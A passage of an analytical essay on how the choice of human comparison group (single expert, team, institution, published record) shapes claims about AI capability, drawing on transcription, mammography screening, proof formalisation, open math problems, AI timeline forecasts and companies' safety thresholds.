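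In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measure, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had to estimate the human time for most of the longest tasks instead of measuring it. Long human baselines are expensive, and they become the most important ones as models improve. When the human time is estimated, the horizon depends on someone's judgement of how long an expert would take, much as the AtCoder margin depends on Psyho's.

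RE-Bench (2024), an earlier METR project, suggested that people benefit more from extra time than AI does. Human experts and AI agents worked on seven AI engineering problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. But the 32 hours were a total across several attempts, so the human score at that length was partly a best-of-several score, and some of the apparent benefit of working longer came from having more attempts.

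Giving people more hours no longer reliably puts them ahead of newer systems. In 2025 Psyho overtook OpenAI's model in the later hours of a ten-hour contest, but in 2026 the AI led by so much after two days that he thought people would need several more days to catch up. In the algorithm final, the system used the extra hours to solve two problems that it had repeatedly failed. Psyho commented that the AI was past the stage where it found a solution either quickly or not at all. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best specialists with less than half their computing time. These results cover only problems that a program can score and that involve at most a couple of weeks of human work.

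## Institutions: checking, specialisation, time and the published record

Checking, specialisation, time and access to earlier results can each raise an institutional baseline above what a single team achieves in an afternoon, though by different amounts. Checking is the easiest to measure, because researchers can count the errors before and after a second person reviews the work.

### Transcribing telephone calls

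In 2016 Microsoft claimed that its software transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested it on a standard set of recordings from 2000. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in one part, called Switchboard, and friends and relatives talk about whatever they like in the other, called CallHome. The score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. If someone says "I was at home" and the transcript reads "I is home", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the error rate is 50%.

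On the Switchboard part of the test, Microsoft's software had an error rate of 5.8% and the human baseline was 5.9%. This part has about 21,400 words, so the software made about 21 fewer errors. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), who had both worked on the software, acknowledged in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that the difference was not statistically significant.

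Microsoft took its human baseline from a commercial transcription company that it already used every week. One transcriber transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected errors. Microsoft included the test recordings in a week's work without pointing them out, so it measured professionals doing their ordinary job. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the software, without the rest of the conversation.

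IBM's researchers thought 5.9% looked high, because people in the field often quoted an older estimate of 4%. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports a second measurement, which IBM made with its own transcription supplier, Appen. Three people transcribed the recordings independently, listening to them three or four times. A fourth, senior transcriber then corrected each transcript, listening once or twice more.

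| | Microsoft, 2016 | IBM, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers | One, and a second person who corrected errors | Three working independently, and a fourth who corrected all three transcripts |
| Knowledge of the test | None | The company knew and took an active part |
| Selection and preparation | Whoever did that week's work, with no special instructions | People with good results on earlier projects, who learned the conventions of the reference transcripts |
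| Audio | Separate short clips | The whole conversation |
| Score reported | The one finished transcript | The best of the three corrected transcripts |
| Error rate on Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Error rate on CallHome | 11.3% | 6.8% |

Saon and colleagues published the error rates of all three transcribers before and after the correction, so readers can see where the lower human figure came from.

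| IBM's transcribers | Switchboard before correction | Switchboard after | CallHome before correction | CallHome after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.1% | 5.6% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| Second | 5.3% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Third | 5.7% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Average | 5.7% | 5.3% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

On Switchboard, the average IBM transcriber was slightly better than Microsoft's pair even before correction. Correction lowered the error rate by 0.4 percentage points, and reporting the best transcriber instead of the average lowered it by another 0.2. The second listener took about 14% as much time as the first and removed about 7% of the errors. The best transcriber gained the least from checking, as expected of someone who leaves fewer errors to find.

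On CallHome, by contrast, 3.4 points of the 4.5-point gap between the two human baselines existed before any correction or selection, so the number of people can't explain that part. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that hearing the whole conversation helped IBM's transcribers with unfamiliar words and ways of speaking, which matters more when old friends are talking than when strangers are.

IBM picked the best of three transcribers using their scores on the test itself, and the 5.1% is that person's error rate. Luck probably played only a small part, since the same person had the lowest error rate on both sets of recordings, before and after correction.

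Microsoft's 2016 system combined several separately trained models. According to Stolcke and Droppo, the individual models had error rates of 6.4% to 7.7% on Switchboard, all higher than the human rate of 5.9%. The system reached 5.8% only by pooling the models' outputs, whereas neither Microsoft nor IBM pooled the human transcripts. A word-by-word vote among IBM's three transcribers could have removed many of the errors that only one of them had made.

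In August 2017 Microsoft announced that its system had reached an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, matching the best of IBM's three human transcribers and beating their average. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) concludes that human performance "falls within a range depending on the level of effort expended". Its evaluation covered only Switchboard. On CallHome, Microsoft had claimed a narrow win over humans in 2016, with 11.0% against 11.3%, but IBM then measured human error at 6.8%, far below both Microsoft's result and the 10.3% of IBM's own system.

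The two companies also disagreed about whether Switchboard was a fair test. Saon and colleagues objected that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training data, so the software might have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that the software made fewer errors on those 36 (5.9%) than on the other four (7.5%), but so did the human transcribers (6.0% and 7.7%), who had not trained on any of the speakers. The four new speakers were probably harder to understand, although four people are too few to be sure.

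Nobody knows how low the human error rate could go. Stolcke and Droppo point out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would probably make even fewer errors, and ask how much human effort the comparison should allow. On similar recordings, very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. People also made the reference transcript, so some of the "errors" may be places where the transcriber was right.

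The right protocol depends on the claim. A company that wants to replace its weekly transcription service needs to know how accurate that service is, which is what Microsoft's first protocol measured. A claim that software transcribes speech as well as people can requires IBM's protocol, or a stricter one. Later writers have sometimes confused the figures. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that human error rates can be as low as 5.8% and that other studies have used this number as a benchmark. But 5.8% was the error rate of Microsoft's software, and IBM's transcribers had a lower one.

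### Two readers for every mammogram

In breast screening, checking is part of the normal procedure. Several countries, including Sweden, have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they disagree, a third reader or a meeting decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

In an invented example, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and each of two readers working alone would find 36 of the cancers and recall 300 healthy women. Some of the two readers' mistakes differ, so a second reader and arbitration can improve on the result of one reader.

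| | Cancers found, of 60 | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Either reader alone | 36 | 300 |
| Everyone flagged by at least one reader | 44 | 500 |
| After arbitration | 43 | 150 |
| An AI system alone | 39 | 250 |

The second reader finds eight cancers that the first missed but adds 200 false alarms. Arbitration then rejects most of the false alarms and only one of the cancers. The AI system in the last row finds more cancers than either radiologist and recalls fewer healthy women, so its developer could truthfully call it better than a radiologist. But it finds fewer cancers than the screening programme as a whole and recalls more healthy women.

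A 2020 study by Google Health compared an AI system with the first reader, the second reader and their consensus. Such comparisons test whether a program could replace one reader or the whole panel, but not what happens when radiologists and a program work together, which is how a hospital is more likely to use one.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested that arrangement. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the AI sorted the mammograms into those that one radiologist would read and those that two would.

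The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. When the radiologists read a mammogram, nobody can prove that they have missed a cancer, but two years of follow-up reveal many of the missed ones.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers between groups of this size. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial did achieve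 its aim of showing that AI-supported screening is not meaningfully worse than double reading.

The clearer gains were in detection and workload. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* repeats the trial's earlier results: 29% more cancers detected at screening, no increase in false positives and 44% less reading for radiologists. The headline is wrong about interval cancers, since the AI group had slightly fewer of them. A 44% reduction from two readings per mammogram leaves about 1.1, so if every mammogram was read at least once, only around one in eight can have had a second reader.

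Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that the screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared. According to epocrates, sensitivity was 73.8% in the double-reading group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. If the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group were the 26.2% that double reading missed, it found about 262. AI-supported screening found 29% more, or about 338, and had 82 interval cancers, which would make its sensitivity about 80%.

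The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found afterwards. Because the women were randomly assigned to two similar groups, most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some are dangerous cancers that doctors could now treat earlier, and others may be slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish them.

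epocrates draws the lesson that single reading with AI may be an alternative to double reading. That goes a little beyond what the trial tested, because the AI still sent some mammograms to two radiologists, and a radiologist read every one. Gommers and colleagues have evidence that a procedure with AI and fewer human readings is at least as good as a procedure with two human readers. Their trial has no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show that an AI matches two radiologists.

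### Producing a proof and checking one

Double reading takes minutes per patient, while the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, took the mathematical community several decades. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers.

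The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 15,000 pages long and consists of more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Scientific American notes that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages. The mathematicians divided the work by method and by type of group, so nobody had to master the whole proof. Unlike a team in an experiment, most of them never worked together and relied on each other's published results.

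This division of labour meant that the other members of the group could not, in practice, recognise the correct answer when they saw it, even though a proof is the standard example of a demonstrably correct answer. At an hour per page, a single mathematician would need more than seven working years to check 15,000 pages. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* discusses the roles that trust and consensus played instead.

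That trust was mostly justified, but 韩 (2026), in a Chinese newspaper report on computer checking, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, mentions one important gap that mathematicians closed only after more than 20 years, with a two-volume work of 1,220 pages.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a complete version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines. Those 24 days are not directly comparable with the decades of human work on the original, because the mathematicians had to find the proof, while the agents mainly had to translate it and fill in the steps that the articles left out. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they followed the first-generation human proof and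 gave the agents an initial blueprint.

A fair human baseline for this work is therefore an earlier effort by people to check a proof by computer. In the example 韩 reports, 15 people took six years to formalise the theorem of Feit and Thompson (1963), an early part of the classification.

| Task | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof of the classification | About 100 mathematicians | Several decades |
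| Formalising one theorem within it | 15 people | Six years |
| Formalising four theorems within it, including the same one | An AI system from a team at Tsinghua and Warwick universities, with people deciding doubtful points | Just over six months |
| Formalising the whole classification | Up to 31 people at Axiom and dozens of AI agents | 24 days |

The AI-assisted teams still used far less labour than the 15 people. If all of Axiom's 31 named contributors had worked on each of the 24 days, they would have spent about two person-years on the entire classification, compared with up to 90 on the single theorem. Both figures are inexact, because the 15 people probably had other duties and Axiom's 24 days do not include the time it took to develop its agents. Nobody has published the cost of the computing, and proof software improved between the two projects, but none of these factors comes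 close to explaining the difference.

Lean can replace the human checker because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. People still need to read the definitions and the final statement and confirm that they mean what mathematicians intended, which one specialist can do without reading the 43 million lines.

Strict checking also showed how well the human institution had checked the published arguments. Most of the problems that Axiom found in them were small, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough for the company to call noteworthy, or about one in every 440 pages. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton and colleagues proved it by another route.

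Checking mathematics can involve producing some. The Axiom project had to repair a faulty argument, and it also yielded a new result in group theory. Still, nearly all of the mathematical ideas came from the published articles, so a claim that the system outdid the hundred mathematicians would confuse checking mathematics with producing it. The project does support the claim that a small staff with AI agents can check mathematics far faster and more thoroughly than the field had done itself.

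### What the growth of team authorship can show

The classification is an extreme case of the wider growth of team authorship in science, which Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi documented in 2007. The number of authors on papers can't establish that a team is the natural baseline for research, or that teams do better research than individuals.

The number of authors on a paper depends partly on custom. If a professor who used to publish alone and thank four assistants in a footnote starts listing all four as authors, the professor's papers go from one author to five, although the work is the same. Other causes of longer author lists change the work without making the group better at thinking. Telescopes and clinical trials need many people to run them, and some funding bodies prefer applications from several institutions.

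Comparing the success of team papers with that of single-author papers is also difficult because researchers aren't assigned to teams at random. Strong researchers attract more offers to collaborate, and promising projects attract more collaborators. A paper with five authors could also collect more citations than an equally good paper by one person, because each author can tell colleagues about it and cite it in later work. An experiment such as *The Task Space* avoids these problems by assigning people at random, but only for tasks that take minutes.

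Counting authors per paper also misses the cooperation that built the classification of finite simple groups. Feit and Thompson's paper counts as the work of a two-person team, but their result became part of a proof by a hundred people. The field's advantage over a single pair came mostly from later authors being able to build on what the pair had published.

Researchers now tend to work in teams, as the growth of team authorship shows. If most papers in a field have six authors, a single specialist is an unrealistic baseline for a claim that AI can do that field's research, whatever the reason for the team size.

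### Open problems as a human baseline

An AI system that solves an open problem surpasses the published record on that problem, which is what the field achieved with all its specialists, checking and time. A test against people working for a few hours cannot support such a strong claim about a single problem.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives an idea of how hard people may have already tried to solve a problem. It sorts unsolved problems into four tiers by the importance of a solution. In the second-lowest tier, a solution would be worth about as much as a strong researcher's typical output. A problem in the lowest tier was posed at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams of mathematicians have worked on it. Two failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is beyond experts. If every team had a 20% chance of solving it, two independent teams would both fail 64% of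 the time, while ten would all fail only 11% of the time.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 groups, each on one problem, and the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

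Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%, or about 100. Of all the problems posed, it fully solved about 6% and made progress on about 9%. The results include 90 from a list of 500 leading open problems ranked by AI systems, and at least three that Leech and colleagues consider worthy of a Fields Medal. The mathematician Tim Santens said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought of one of them as "complete science fiction".

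The model went further on each of these problems than any mathematician who had tried it. This does not show that the model now outperforms mathematics as a whole, because the list of 4,000, like BioMysteryBench's "human-difficult" questions, contains only problems that people had not solved. The model could not do worse than people on such a list.

Suppose that 1,000 problems are open in January. By October, mathematicians have solved 100 of them, and a developer gives its model the other 900, of which it solves 90. The developer can announce 90 solutions that the whole field had failed to find, but the model never tried the 100 problems that people solved. It might have solved most of them, since they were probably easier, or it might have missed some that people found straightforward. To compare the model with the field, someone would have to fix the list in January, withhold the human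 solutions from the model, and count what each had solved by December.

The 9% success rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on who chose the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a different list of problems could produce that difference without the model having become worse. Sometimes the developer gives no rate. In August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

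Knowing the number of attempts at least lets readers estimate the cost of a success. Leech and colleagues put the computing for each October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. There were almost 11 attempts for every problem with progress, so if the failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. Nobody has a comparable figure for mathematicians, whose failed attempts rarely leave any record. Their spending on a famous problem over several decades must be far higher, but most of that money also paid for teaching and other results.

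The model also drew on the field's earlier work. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts that a favourite technique of his, and two papers that used it, turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He was stunned that the problems had anything in common. This does not make the comparison unfair, because a human mathematician would have had the same papers to draw on. But the model beat the record of October 2026 with the help of that record, and there is no evidence here that it could have built up the last century of mathematics by itself.

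Solving stated problems is only part of a research field's work. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and invent the definitions and frameworks in which the answers make sense. People had already done that for all 4,000 problems on OpenAI's list. The field also checks its results. Leech and colleagues count three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones, which they call normal for mathematics at this level. Lean had checked 42% of the results, and mathematicians or other software still had to referee the rest.

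Finally, a field turns results into knowledge that its members can use. In *The Mathocalypse*, a computer scientist's reaction to the release, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects uses to follow if the relevant mathematicians come to understand the new ideas. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research, unless people are content to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

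## Which comparison group supports which claim

An AI system can beat one expert but lose to a group of five, so developers need a human baseline that fits their claim. For each of six common claims, the table lists the comparison group needed, the conditions the AI and the humans must share, a published case, and an overstatement to avoid.

| Claim | Comparator it needs | Conditions to match | Published case | Overstatement to avoid |
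|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can do one professional's task | A typical member of the occupation, chosen before anyone sees the work | Same brief and files; graders who do not know who did the work | GDPval: GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons | "It can do the professional's job" |
| It outperforms most experts | A stated percentile of specialists, each tested in their own field | Same questions, tools and time; enough people to locate the percentile | Metaculus, summer 2026: the best bot finished behind four of ten professional forecasters | "It forecasts better than professionals" |
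| It outperforms every expert | The best of a stated number of leading experts | Same deadline and submission limits; computing cost disclosed | AtCoder 2026: OpenAI's system beat all 12 finalists | "It would beat the 12 working together" |
| It can replace a team | An interacting team with the specialties the work requires | Same hours; a computer for each member; members who are used to working together | ICPC finals 2025: OpenAI's system solved 12 problems, the best student team 11 | "It can replace a software department" |
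| It can do an organisation's work | The organisation's normal procedure, with its checks and its time | Ordinary cases; follow-up long enough to reveal mistakes | Telephone transcripts, 2016: Microsoft's software had 5.8% errors, a commercial service 5.9% | "It transcribes as well as people can" |
| It goes beyond what people have achieved | The published record on a stated date | Problems listed in advance; failures counted; independent checking | Mathematics, October 2026: OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of about 4,000 open problems | "It outperforms the whole field" |

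A system can match the group in a later row and still fall short of the group in an earlier one. The 12 AtCoder finalists were a far stronger group than GDPval's professionals, but they competed on a handful of contest problems, while GDPval covers 44 occupations. A claim therefore has to state the tasks as well as the people. "Our model matches expert mathematicians" could become "Our model solved 5 of 23 FrontierMath problems with one attempt at each, while eight teams, given four and a half hours, solved an average of 4.4 each and 8 collectively."

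A less ambitious claim can be tested against less experienced people. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had, by its own metrics, reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A fair baseline for that claim is an ordinary intern with the same instructions and the same supervisor. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. TasteVal and FrontierMath can't show that a system does this, because both supply the question. OpenAI also said that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures how much the agents work, but doesn't compare their output with what people would have produced.

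### Auditing human baselines

Wei and colleagues drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop a framework of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They turned the recommendations into a checklist, used it to review 115 human baseline studies and published the data. Researchers can also use the checklist before they recruit anyone.

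A mistake in designing, running or reporting a human baseline can spoil it. Microsoft's medical test had a weak design because its generalists worked in isolation. The FrontierMath teams probably had too little time, which was a weakness in how the baseline was run. ARC Prize's mismatched figures of 98% and 100% were a weakness in reporting.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a rule that would expose many of these problems. Developers must briefly justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. A company that compared a model's average run with the best of five chemists would have to explain why. Developers must also describe what resources the participants had. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models'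 scores or experts' judgement.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but often inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. The standard came out a few months after the reports, so the comparison shows what these developers did before they had a checklist, not what they do now.

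Even a developer who reports every detail can choose the wrong comparison group. Suppose a company states that its model scored 65%, and that 12 chemists with doctorates, recruited through two universities, averaged 60% without reference books. The company could write "outperforms experts" in the headline, although three of the chemists working together might have scored 80%.

Official guidance from 2026 offers little help with that choice. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* advises them to decide why they are running a test and to define precisely what it measures before they start. For comparisons between AI and an alternative, it recommends validated baselines, such as human performance, that are "statistically robust".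 Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

But the document covers only automated tests. It excludes the interpretation of results and "expert capability assessment", which tests whether AI can perform specialised tasks at a professional level. The Network refers readers to other documents for tests of AI agents and for studies of how much AI helps its users, but not for expert assessment, where the choice between one expert and a team matters most.

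### Human baselines inside forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will reach the human level also use a human baseline, and two prominent forecasts from 2026 use very different ones. The first, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), comes from the April and May answers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. The panel considered a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so professionals who improve with AI tools do not raise it. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

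The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. "AGI by 2050" would overstate the experts' confidence, because the date is conditional. Someone who held all the median expert views would give only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

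In the second forecast, from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The comparison group is therefore a much better team than any company now employs, but without the AI tools that researchers use today. The same group's earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", has a weaker comparison group. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) define it as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

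| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 90th-percentile professional | Team of the world's best researchers, without AI |
| Range of work | Every mainly non-physical occupation | AI research |
| Who answered | A large panel | The authors of the forecast |
| When | April and May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Date | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | 2027, without a substantial slowdown |

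The dates differ by 20 to 23 years. The range of work could explain some of the gap, since an AI can replace AI researchers without also being a better lawyer or accountant than nine in ten professionals. But Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is stricter than the 90th percentile, so it should have received the later date if both groups had the same expectations. The panel's median expert gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the 90th percentile by 2039, or about 20% without the assumption that it does so this century.

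Most of the disagreement must therefore come from who answered, when, and on what evidence. One of the panel's questions shows how much the answer depends on who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, although the task, human baseline and survey date were the same for all three groups.

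The panel might also have given earlier dates if it had seen the evidence that arrived after the survey. The three groups' median forecasts for the longest task length that AI would manage by the end of 2026, again at 80% success, were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Lifland and colleagues wrote six months later, in November, and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing had the biggest influence on their new dates. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

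A forecaster's comparison group can also change within a single publication. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its milestone in a footnote as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the definition in its main text requires only the 90th percentile. In the imaginary profession from the section on single experts, where scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the 90th percentile would be about 73, while the best of 1,000 people would be expected to score about 92. Journalists who quote the date with the footnote's definition would attribute a much bolder forecast to the panel.

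### Comparators in the companies' safety rules

Leading AI companies also use human comparators in their safety rules, which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. The thresholds in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Threshold | What the AI has to match or exceed | Date or cost attached |
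|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | One world-leading specialist | A world with only the AI of 2023 |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research, first test | All the company's research scientists and engineers | At most five times the human cost |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research, second test | Twice the normal pace of AI progress | Fastest sustained pace without significant AI help |
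| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High | The effect of giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant | Researchers' 2024 baseline |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | A research scientist, or five times the pace of progress | Pace of 2024, for several months |
| Google | AI research, acceleration | A pace substantially above historical rates | None |
| Google | AI research, automation | Any team of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities | Roughly the same total cost |

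The comparison group should depend on what currently prevents the harm. Anthropic's weapons threshold refers to one person because the obstacle for a well-funded team with recent PhDs is recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. An AI that could fill that role would remove the obstacle, even if a team of such specialists could easily outperform it.

A company that advertises its model after testing it against weak experts overstates what the model can do. In a safety rule, the comparison group can instead be too strong, because a company that waits for its model to beat that group may add safeguards too late. For example, an AI could speed up research dramatically but still need 50 people to direct it. It would fail any test of full replacement, but Anthropic's second test, OpenAI's pace test and Google's acceleration threshold would all cover it.

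Some of the wording leaves the comparison group unclear. OpenAI's Critical threshold mentions a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could mean better than a typical scientist or better than the best one. Google's "any team" most naturally means that the AI could do the work of whichever team one picked. That is still less demanding than Anthropic's first test, because an AI that can do each team's work separately might not manage the coordination between them. OpenAI's rules may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical cybersecurity threshold.

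A claim about the pace of progress uses an institutional baseline, because it compares a company that uses AI with what that company or its field achieved before. Anthropic defines "double the rate" as making as much progress in one year as the old rate would produce in two. In its example, developers normally triple both their computing and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would require a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026 because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a much lower threshold if progress also depends on computing, since researchers who work twice as fast may still be limited by the same number of chips.

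In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the document released with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Because Anthropic relied on the expected pace of progress, the announcement does not show that AI could replace its researchers, which is the first test.

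Outside estimates of that pace vary widely. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In Anthropic's example, 1.3 times the old rate would mean a 17-fold gain in a year, and 3 times would mean a 729-fold gain. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. The choice of historical period matters too. Anthropic's definition also requires twice the fastest sustained pace, which would be more than twice METR's historical rate if that rate is an average.

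METR, which had access to non-public data from Anthropic, agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The pace of progress can double before there is enough data to confirm it, whereas a test against people gives a result the same day.

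OpenAI has since proposed a capability limit that also depends on the choice of human comparison group. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". If "people" means the best individual, the system that won AtCoder has already passed the limit in contest programming, whereas if it means large organisations, developers could go much further.

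### The cost of testing teams

Critics object that team baselines are expensive and produce few data points. The forty or so people at the FrontierMath competition produced eight team scores instead of forty individual ones.

If team scores varied as much as individual scores, the average of eight teams of five would have a margin of error about 2.2 times as wide as the average of 40 individuals (the square root of 40/8). Team scores usually vary less, because each combines the abilities of several people. If every team scored the average of its members, the two averages would be equally precise. If every team matched its best member and individual scores followed a bell curve, the team margin would be about 1.5 times as wide.

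That loss is small compared with the error from testing the wrong group. In the second case, the average team would score 1.16 standard deviations above the average individual. The standard error of the average would be 0.16 standard deviations with forty individuals and 0.24 with eight teams. A developer who tested individuals to support a claim that its system can replace a team would therefore gain a little precision but understate the average team's score by more than a standard deviation.

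A small sample is a more serious problem for claims about beating everyone than for claims about beating the average. By the 95% standard used earlier, a system that beats 40 randomly chosen individuals might still lose to about 7% of the profession, and one that beats eight randomly chosen teams might still lose to about 31% of such teams. A developer who tests against eight teams can make a reasonable claim about the average team but hardly any claim about the best one.

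Testing teams need not cost more in wages than testing individuals. Epoch AI would have paid the FrontierMath participants the same amount if they had worked alone that afternoon. The cost rises when researchers want as many teams as they would have had individuals. TasteVal's 24 expert runs cost about $219,000, so replacing each expert with a team of three would have cost roughly $657,000 if the teams had taken as long.

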